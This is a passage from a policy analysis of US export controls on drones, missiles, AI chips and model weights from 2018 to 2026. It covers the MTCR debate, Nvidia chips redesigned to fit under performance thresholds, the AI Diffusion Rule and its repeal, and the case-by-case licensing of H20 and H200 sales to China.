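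Van Diepen warned in 2018 that an exemption for drones could lead to one for missiles. The January 2025 guidance partly confirmed his warning, though it covered only selected partners and was issued by the United States, not the regime as a whole. He now also objects to separating space launchers from missiles. The two use much the same technology, and Western governments have cited this overlap in opposing Iranian and North Korean space rockets. An American policy of helping some countries with space launchers but not with missiles makes that argument harder to defend.

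Karako answers that the regime no longer restrains the countries that matter. Iran and North Korea now supply drones and missiles to Russia, itself a member. Precision guidance has made missiles useful without nuclear warheads, so owning them is no longer a reliable sign of nuclear ambitions. In CSIS's discussion of the September policy, he added that leaving the MTCR would not leave exports unrestricted, because American rules on fighter exports already cover human rights and the protection of technology. The critics' best reply is that Karako himself credits the regime with slowing several missile programmes and providing the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep in 2004, so a shared limit can be useful in negotiations even when some countries ignore it.

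The two sides also disagree about what creates new competitors. Karako argues that American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries. Van Diepen thinks the new policy will create competitors by letting American companies support foreign missile and space programmes. Both can be right, because a country that cannot buy finished drones has a reason to build its own, and receiving the technology would enable it to do so. The case for looser rules is therefore stronger for complete aircraft than for designs and production equipment.

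Karako's example of Ukraine is less convincing. He says MTCR restrictions explain why Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars and not American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, but the presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone as small as the Bayraktar. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that Washington withheld larger models because it feared their technology would fall into enemy hands.

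Karako argues more broadly that allies with strong conventional missiles will have less reason to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies and Prevent New Nuclear* makes a similar case for the January 2025 guidance. The argument is plausible for countries that doubt American protection, but South Korea does not fit it well. It has been free of American missile limits since 2021, yet Karako cites later polls showing support there for nuclear arms.

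Dent and Rumley take a position between the two. They welcome the September policy because American partners turned to China when Washington refused to sell to them, but they write that being able to compete with China in drone sales "is not, in itself, a strategy". They want Washington to agree strict nonproliferation terms with each buyer and monitor compliance.

CSIS authors have proposed going further. Sean Wilson and Clayton Swope would separate drones from cruise missiles in the MTCR's text, and let the other members proceed without Russia if it blocked the change. That would at least replace the US interpretation with a shared rule. Karako supports a bill in Congress that would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and major non-NATO allies. The bill is meant for America's closest allies, but it could also cover missile sales to the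 Gulf, because the State Department described Saudi Arabia as a major non-NATO ally in July 2026.

Karako also wants the United States to help Japan and Australia produce long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. Ford's argument about presumptions does not apply to exports of Category I factories, because the guidelines ban them outright "until further notice". All three American policy changes left that ban in place. To supply a complete factory, the United States would have to persuade the other members to change the guidelines, break the rule openly or leave the regime.

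## 2022 to 2024: Performance limits on AI chips and the chips designed to fit under them

The United States set a new export threshold for AI chips in October 2022, between its first and second relaxations of drone policy. It tightened the threshold in 2023 and added a control on memory in 2024.

The AI chip limits had a different aim from the old computer limits. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. According to a public comment summarised by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), he contrasted this with an earlier "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. A sliding scale requires officials to keep raising the limit. A fixed limit suits Sullivan's aim better because the chips it allows fall further behind the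 best ones as technology improves.

Officials also needed a new measure because the 2006 formula for computers excluded arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, performs 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia (2020). Even at the higher of the formula's two weights, one A100 scores 17.6 weighted teraflops, below the limit of 29 in force at the time.

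### The two conditions of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the classification 3A090 for chips that met both of these conditions:

- **Processing performance:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Link speed:** the chip could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in both directions combined.

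A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertised, excluding gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed.

Both conditions matter for training large models because developers split the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results. A fast chip with a slow link spends much of its time waiting for data. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, which kept it narrow but also let designers avoid it by keeping a chip below either limit.

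Any chip that met both conditions needed a licence for export to China, and officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The rule also applied to chips made abroad with American technology. The bureau expected about 1,600 more applications a year. It imposed the control unilaterally but promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted a similar one.

A second rule required a seller to get a licence if it knew its chips were going into a supercomputer in China, even if each chip performed only 8 trillion operations per second. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

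In principle, the supercomputer rule dealt with the clusters of weaker machines that had undermined the old computer limits. But it depended on what the seller knew about the buyer's plans, as the lower limits for military buyers had in the 1990s. The bureau expected it and a related rule for chip factories to add only five applications a year.

### The A800 and H800

The A100 was just over the new threshold. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but a 400 GB/s link, according to CSIS. The slower link put the A800 outside the control.

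In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a similar modification of its newer H100. The H100 has more than three times the A100's processing performance and a 900 GB/s link, which Nvidia cut to below 600 GB/s for the H800. Five months after the United States restricted the A100, Chinese companies could therefore buy a much more powerful chip without a licence.

CSIS writes that manufacturers could also get around the link limit by selling chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could raise later. The 2022 rule already covered chips "programmable to have" a fast link, so its text should have ruled this out. Nvidia did not need this workaround, because permanently reducing the link speed was legal and left a chip that was still good for training. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered training capability "nearly comparable"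 to that of the controlled ones.

### The October 2023 repair

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed condition and kept the 4,800 line. That alone brought the A800 and H800 under control. (In its reply to one public comment the bureau wrote that it was retaining the link-speed condition, but the final text of 3A090 does not contain it.) The new rule also gave the processing measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density:

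- TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length
- performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Datasheet speeds normally include it already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Applicable die area is the total area of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that use the non-planar transistors of advanced manufacturing processes.

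Limits on performance density prevent buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and together they would do as much arithmetic as the original. But each would have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would be the same and a density limit would apply. A chip one-tenth the size of an H100 would not be covered, because its TPP would be about 1,580 and the density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

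For data-center chips bound for China, the new rule worked as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, which officials could reject within 25 days |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, which officials could reject within 25 days |
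| Any other combination | | No licence under 3A090 |

CSIS describes the 2023 change as a cut in the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figures apply only to chips that also meet a density threshold. The threshold of 5.92 is the density of a chip that scores 4,800 on a die of about 811 square millimetres, nearly the size of the H100's. The rule therefore also covers smaller chips with as much performance per square millimetre as that chip.

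Without the link condition, the rule would have covered more gaming chips, because they can do arithmetic quickly. The bureau exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and allowed sales of more powerful gaming chips to China after advance notice. This part of the rule is less objective than the rest, because it depends on what the maker designed the chip for.

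The bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It reviewed applications for most of the added countries with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

### Five chips under the two rules

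The H100's TPP would be about twice as high if the rule counted sparsity. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, while Lockwood lists 1,978.9 trillion without it. The rule uses the lower figure, which is multiplied by 8 to give a TPP of 15,831. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* gives the die area as 814 square millimetres, so the density, or TPP divided by die area, is 19.4. The A100's die is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0.

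Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. To stay under the density limit of 3.2 as well, it needed more than 740 square millimetres of applicable die area. On a die the size of the H100's, its density would be about 2.9.

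The table is based on the assumptions that the A800 and H800 differ from the original chips only in the link and that the H20's die is the same size as the H100's.

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,831 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
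| H800 | 15,831 | Below 600 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule limited processing performance much more strictly. The H800 had all of the H100's processing performance, while the H20 had 15% of it. Nvidia could give the H20 a full-speed link because the rule no longer restricted link speed.

Nvidia also adapted quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote about Nvidia's H20 in an article that the Institute for Progress dates to 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule was due to take effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo criticised Nvidia for redesigning chips around the limits and said that if a redesigned chip let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 stayed on sale in China until April 2025, when the US government restricted it, a decision it later reversed.

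### Why the H20 was still useful

TPP measures arithmetic performance, but how fast a chip runs a trained model often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all, running on a single H100:

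- **Reading the weights:** the H100's memory supplies 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds.
- **Doing the arithmetic:** each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in total. At the H100's full 8-bit speed this takes about 0.07 milliseconds.

The H100's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. On an H20 the same arithmetic takes about 0.47 milliseconds, still far less than the time spent reading from memory. A chip with 15% of the H100's processing performance can therefore match its speed at producing tokens if it has equally fast memory, and exceed it with faster memory. The Institute for Progress, citing SemiAnalysis, says the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at running models. In this example, a 20% advantage would require memory that reads about 4 terabytes per second.

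The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, while the arithmetic grows with each request. In the same example, the H20 would fall behind the H100 at about 45 simultaneous requests. Real systems also read stored data for each conversation, which takes more memory bandwidth and helps the H20. In training, a chip uses each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic matters much more. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100's processing performance.

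In 2022 it was reasonable for the controls to focus on training, because running models was a small part of developing them. That changed with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which generate long chains of text before they answer. Developers also run models to produce training data and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. The TPP threshold stayed the same but became a poorer guide to what a chip could contribute to advanced AI.

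### The December 2024 control on memory

The next rule dealt with memory, but only when it was sold separately from a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked in layers close to the processor. CSIS says HBM can supply 3.35 terabytes of data per second, compared with 25 gigabytes for traditional memory, and that the ban on sales to China covers HBM2E and all more advanced versions.

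High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in some ways easier to control than processors. According to CSIS, three companies made all of the world's HBM in 2023: SK Hynix, with 53% of the market, Samsung, with 38%, and Micron, with 9%. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, depended on Samsung for the memory in its best AI chips. But SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so the American rule mostly restricted an ally's exports.

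The Institute for Progress points out that the control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Samsung could no longer sell HBM2E to Huawei, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its fast memory attached. The control made sense as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers, who could not remove the memory from an H20 and reuse it, but it did not stop Chinese AI developers from getting the same memory bandwidth by buying American chips. The institute proposed closing the gap by either restricting data-center chips that come with controlled memory or adding memory bandwidth to the chip threshold.

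Chinese buyers also had plenty of warning. Bloomberg reported on the planned memory restrictions in June 2024, almost six months before the bureau issued them, and exporters did not have to comply until 31 December. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei used the time to stockpile at least a year's supply. The bureau knew of this risk, since in 2023 it had defended the sudden start of its first chip rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. It planned a 30-day delay for its 2023 rule, but on 23 October of that year the government told Nvidia to stop exporting the H800 immediately.

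### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

Limits on American chips would achieve little if China could make equivalent ones, so in 2022 the United States also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. It needed help from the Netherlands and Japan because the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron sell chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories want.

After American diplomatic efforts in March 2023, the Dutch government agreed to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The restrictions covered the NXT:2000i model and tools that could help manufacturers print finer patterns. Japan also adopted controls that CSIS considers equivalent to the American ones. These were substantial concessions, because both governments restricted their own companies' sales to China.

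The agreements came too late to keep Chinese factories at the level the United States had intended. The American rules tried to stop advanced production at 14 or 16 nanometres. These numbers are labels for generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC had used deep-ultraviolet machines to print each complex pattern in several simpler steps. This method is slower, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had also used it for its early 7-nanometre chips.

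The United States then went beyond what it had negotiated. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some advanced lithography machines if they contained any American content. In December 2024 it extended its authority to some foreign-made equipment containing even a single chip made with American technology, if the buyer was one of 16 listed Chinese organisations. These steps suggest that the allies' controls still allowed sales that the United States wanted to stop. The United States also offered exemptions to countries such as Germany, South Korea and Singapore to encourage them to adopt similar controls. CSIS warned that aggressive American tariffs could make such cooperation harder.

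### What Chinese developers did with the chips

The H800, which was legal to export only because of its slower link, was on sale for nearly seven months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training V3, one of China's best models, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. V3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, surprised many American policymakers, and some called their release a "Sputnik moment".

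The H20 sold in much larger numbers. China had about a million by April 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered another $16 billion worth, or roughly 1.3 million chips. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s when measured by TPP, but they could equal more than a million H100s for work limited by memory bandwidth.

Evidence also suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese alternatives were weaker. Huawei's 910C reportedly had about 60% of the H100's performance at running models and half of the H20's. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei had enough parts for about a million 910Cs, partly because it used shell companies to buy more than two million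 dies from TSMC in violation of American rules. The institute argued that this number of chips was too small to count as foreign availability.

The supercomputer rule should have limited what buyers could do with all these chips, but its definition could be read in more than one way. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach the rule's limit of 200 petaflops. It used the chip's speed in TF32, a format that takes in 32-bit numbers but calculates with less precision. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, a buyer would need about 4,500. The choice of format matters even more for DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. If they matched the H100's speeds, they would reach about 1,010 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, but only 137 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below it.

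For the $16 billion order, the choice of format matters much less. To keep every system below 200 petaflops, the three companies would have had to divide the chips among roughly 300 to 500 clusters. The institute thought this very unlikely, because large clusters are more efficient. It also suspected that Tencent had already built an H20 supercomputer, but its evidence was indirect. Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning (adjusting a model after its main training), and the institute inferred the cluster's size from how long a smaller one would have taken.

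## 2025: A worldwide limit on chips and model weights is issued and abandoned

The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 restricted which chips Chinese buyers could get, but put little limit on how many chips buyers in most other countries could get. The Biden administration tried to add such a limit in its last week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. It required a licence to export leading AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but exempted much of this trade.

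The bureau gave two main reasons for applying the limit worldwide. First, Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls, and requiring a licence everywhere would let officials see who was buying and attach conditions. Second, training the largest models takes thousands of chips in one place, so a limit on quantity could restrict training without restricting small purchases.

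### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule kept the existing definition of a leading chip, but officials would now add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips a country or company received and limit that total. Linking many weaker machines had undermined the computer limits of the 1990s, but it does much less to defeat a limit on total performance.

The rule sorted countries into three groups:

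- **Close partners:** 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members. Companies based there could buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** this group included China. The presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **Everyone else:** a middle group of well over 100 countries, for which officials would presume approval up to a national allowance and refuse applications above it.

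A company in the middle group could get more chips by becoming a "validated end user", a status that required strict security and a review by several government agencies. The table lists the main allowances as numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, each with a TPP of 15,831.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
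| The same country, with security assurances from its government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One trusted company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

All these figures are totals over the period or up to the date shown, not new purchases each quarter. The small orders needed only notice to the government and did not count against the national allowance, which covered only licensed chips. Trusted companies' chips did not count against it either.

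The rule scheduled the allowance for trusted companies to grow eightfold in two years. BIS set the allowance to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Jake Sullivan had rejected a "sliding scale" of this kind for China in 2022, but the administration now adopted one for countries it trusted more. The national allowance was fixed for three years. Because it was measured in TPP, it would have covered fewer chips as each chip became more powerful.

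Companies based in the United States or a close partner could apply for a broader trusted status, which let them build data centers in most of the world under one authorisation. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 in a single middle-group country, more than that country's entire ordinary allowance. The largest American cloud companies stood to gain most, since few others owned so many chips.

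A separate exception let private companies obtain chips to develop, make or store computing equipment, but not to train models, so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains. The bureau also began requiring exporters to state the memory bandwidth of chips that could go to China after advance notice. Officials would consider whether it exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second when they reviewed these exports, but memory bandwidth was still not part of the licensing threshold.

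### A threshold written in training compute

The control on model weights is the only American export control ever to set its threshold in training compute. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless their developers had published the weights. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

H100s usually do 16-bit training at half their 8-bit speed. If they achieve 40% of that rate in practice, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A country that put its full allowance of 50,000 H100s in one cluster could finish in about two months, while a buyer with the 1,700 chips allowed as a small order would need nearly five years. The small-order exception was therefore well matched to the model threshold, but the national allowance relied on countries spreading their chips among many users.

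Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with a presumption of approval for close partners and of denial for everyone else. Under an exception, companies based in the top group of countries could store weights in most countries if they met security requirements. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology. It put no new limit on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a customer in Warsaw or Mumbai could still use an American model even if the developer could not send its weights there.

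BIS said it treated model weights strictly because they are easy to copy. Smugglers have to move chips physically, but a single theft of weights can give the thief permanent use of the model and let copies spread worldwide.

The control exempted all published weights, however much compute the developer had used. The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. If a company trained an open model further and kept the new model private, it stayed exempt as long as the extra training used no more than the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model.

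Another provision tied the threshold for closed models to the best open one:

- threshold = 10^26 or C, whichever is higher
- C = the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks

Suppose a company publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The threshold for closed models then rises to 3 × 10^26, so a developer can export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. The limit on extra private training of the open model becomes 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

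The bureau designed the threshold to rise because it expected more powerful models to keep appearing abroad. Anyone can download the best open model, so a foreign military gains little by stealing a weaker closed one. The reasoning resembles the Stanford test for computers, but the 2002 computer limit rose because of an industry forecast, while this threshold would have risen when officials found that a comparable model was already public. Tying increases to such a finding is a sound way to distinguish updating a limit from eroding it.

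The provision had two weaknesses. First, C would have been hard to estimate because it depends on whose training methods officials assume, and the bureau noted that closed developers got more capability from the same compute. Second, the provision could only raise the threshold. A foreign company could raise it by publishing a strong model, but officials could not use the provision to lower it when better methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. This problem grows as training-compute limits age. The bureau called compute a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures.

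### Who objected, and why

Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American leadership by restricting technology that was already widely available. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in the middle group would doubt their future supply and look to China. Some companies also argued that isolating the American market would hold back the data centers needed to meet world demand, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

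The argument about Chinese rivals was mostly a forecast, as it had been for computers in 2002. Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China, so a country that reached its allowance in 2025 would have had trouble buying many from China. The forecast was more reasonable for 2027, which mattered because customers plan data centers several years ahead.

Allied governments objected mainly to their place in the ranking. The top group left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, and the European Commission replied that the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Steptoe names Poland and Israel among the allies angered by their middle-group status. Switzerland and India were also in that group, and India's position was especially awkward because the White House had loosened its missile export policy that same month in a way that might benefit India. Saudi Arabia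 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted far more chips than the ordinary allowance permitted.

Supporters could point to the gaps the rule closed. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, before 2025 a Chinese company could buy chips through a third party abroad or rent an overseas data center that had obtained them legally. CSIS concluded that the rule and a companion measure closed most of these routes. The companion measure required chip factories to presume that the advanced chips they made were controlled AI chips unless certain checks showed otherwise. The trusted status also gave foreign data centers a reason to improve their security.

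The rule's supporters make a strong case about smuggling and subsidiaries, but addressing those problems did not require a cap on chip exports to Poland or Switzerland. Requiring licences for Chinese-owned buyers and for countries with a record of diverting chips would have dealt with much of the risk while offending fewer allies.

### Two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

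President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and large chip deals followed. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. The UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

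Even if all 500,000 chips were H100s, their total TPP would be 7.9 billion, ten times the UAE's ordinary three-year allowance. This comparison overstates the change, because American companies with trusted status could have placed some of these chips in the UAE under the old rule. If G42's 100,000 chips were H100s, they would have matched a trusted company's allowance at the end of 2025, but Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP.

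In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion, and fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. These conditions resemble the assurances that governments were to give under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule would have let the UAE at most double its allowance, whereas the volume now depended on negotiation and had no published ceiling. Deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

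### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The May 2025 announcement left the AI Diffusion Rule in the federal regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine the announcement, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department told GAO that the rule would stay in the regulations until the department completed a formal process to remove it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Commerce argued that the announcement was only a first step, but GAO answered that the order to enforcement staff was definitive, whatever happened to the planned repeal.

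BIS was slow to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed possible replacements ranging from a stricter worldwide system to targeted controls on Southeast Asia. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, according to Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the legal risk of each sale themselves.

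The most damaging uncertainty concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains what happened next:

1. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips only, into the section containing the new worldwide licence requirement.
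2. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.
3. The older requirement for those chips now stood in a section that the bureau was largely not enforcing.

The requirement for less powerful chips had stayed where it was. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that this raised the question of whether the bureau was enforcing the subsidiary requirement only for those chips. On that reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for a less powerful AI chip but not for Nvidia's best.

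Kirkland & Ellis (2025) had advised in May 2025 that the earlier rules remained in effect. The bureau took the same position on 31 May 2026, when it told exporters that the subsidiary requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. That is a sensible reading of what the bureau had meant to suspend, but the bureau took more than a year to state it. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the guidance appeared on a Sunday, after an anonymous paper circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

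Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold in the meantime. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. The Washington research organisation FDD (2026) points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, but other customers were building data centers there too. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because a letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence. But according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, officials were worried about purchases of complete servers, which companies other than Nvidia also sell.

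The guidance could not undo those sales, and it let data centers keep using and servicing chips they already had. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said it also left open a gap in the checks chip factories had to make on their customers.

The model-weight control also remained in the regulations but was not enforced, so officials never had to calculate its moving threshold. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used a private letter, rather than this control, to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, apparently over a concern that users could bypass its safeguards, and that the model went offline the same day. A letter is faster than a published threshold, but other developers cannot tell from it where the limit is.

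### Formal repeal in November 2026

The bureau repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after saying it would. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide licence requirement and stated that the rule had "never been enforced". The repeal also ended the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster.

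Two parts of the rule survived. Companies can still use the exception for developing, making and storing chips, and the United States still claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. The bureau also restored the licence requirements for the groups of countries covered before 2025, and described the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as current law. It replaced national allowances with new limits on rented computing power and licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, four of them in Southeast Asia.

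## 2025 to 2026: Advanced chips for China move from refusal to case-by-case licences

The AI Diffusion Rule left the limits on chips for China largely unchanged, and the Trump administration changed them by other means. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the 2023 rule. By January 2026 it was willing to license a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

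| Date | Decision | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | None |
| July 2025 | Officials promise to grant those licences | None |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to share their revenue | 15% |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to H200 sales to approved customers | 25% |
| January 2026 | A published rule moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | 25%, collected as a tariff |

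### From the H20 to the H200

The government imposed the April 2025 requirement by letter and did not change the published threshold. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. These features made the H20 so useful for running models, but total processing performance (TPP) does not measure them. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips and parts it could no longer sell.

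Three months later, officials told Nvidia that they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308.

The revenue share gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, and it was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for considering a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

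The December decision on the H200 raised the share to 25%. It followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This time the government collected its share as an import tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States, incur the tariff and then go on to China. The January rule fits this route because it eases only exports from the United States. An application to ship the chips directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

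### The new line

The rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 did not change which chips need a licence. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 still needs one for China, as do the smaller, denser chips added in 2023. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew a second line above the old one. It now reviews an application case by case if the chip meets both of these conditions:

- **Processing performance:** a TPP below 21,000.
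- **Memory bandwidth:** a total below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting memory packaged with the processor and memory mounted separately.

A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial. The memory condition partly closed an old gap, since the 2025 rule had only required officials to consider memory bandwidth when reviewing certain exports.

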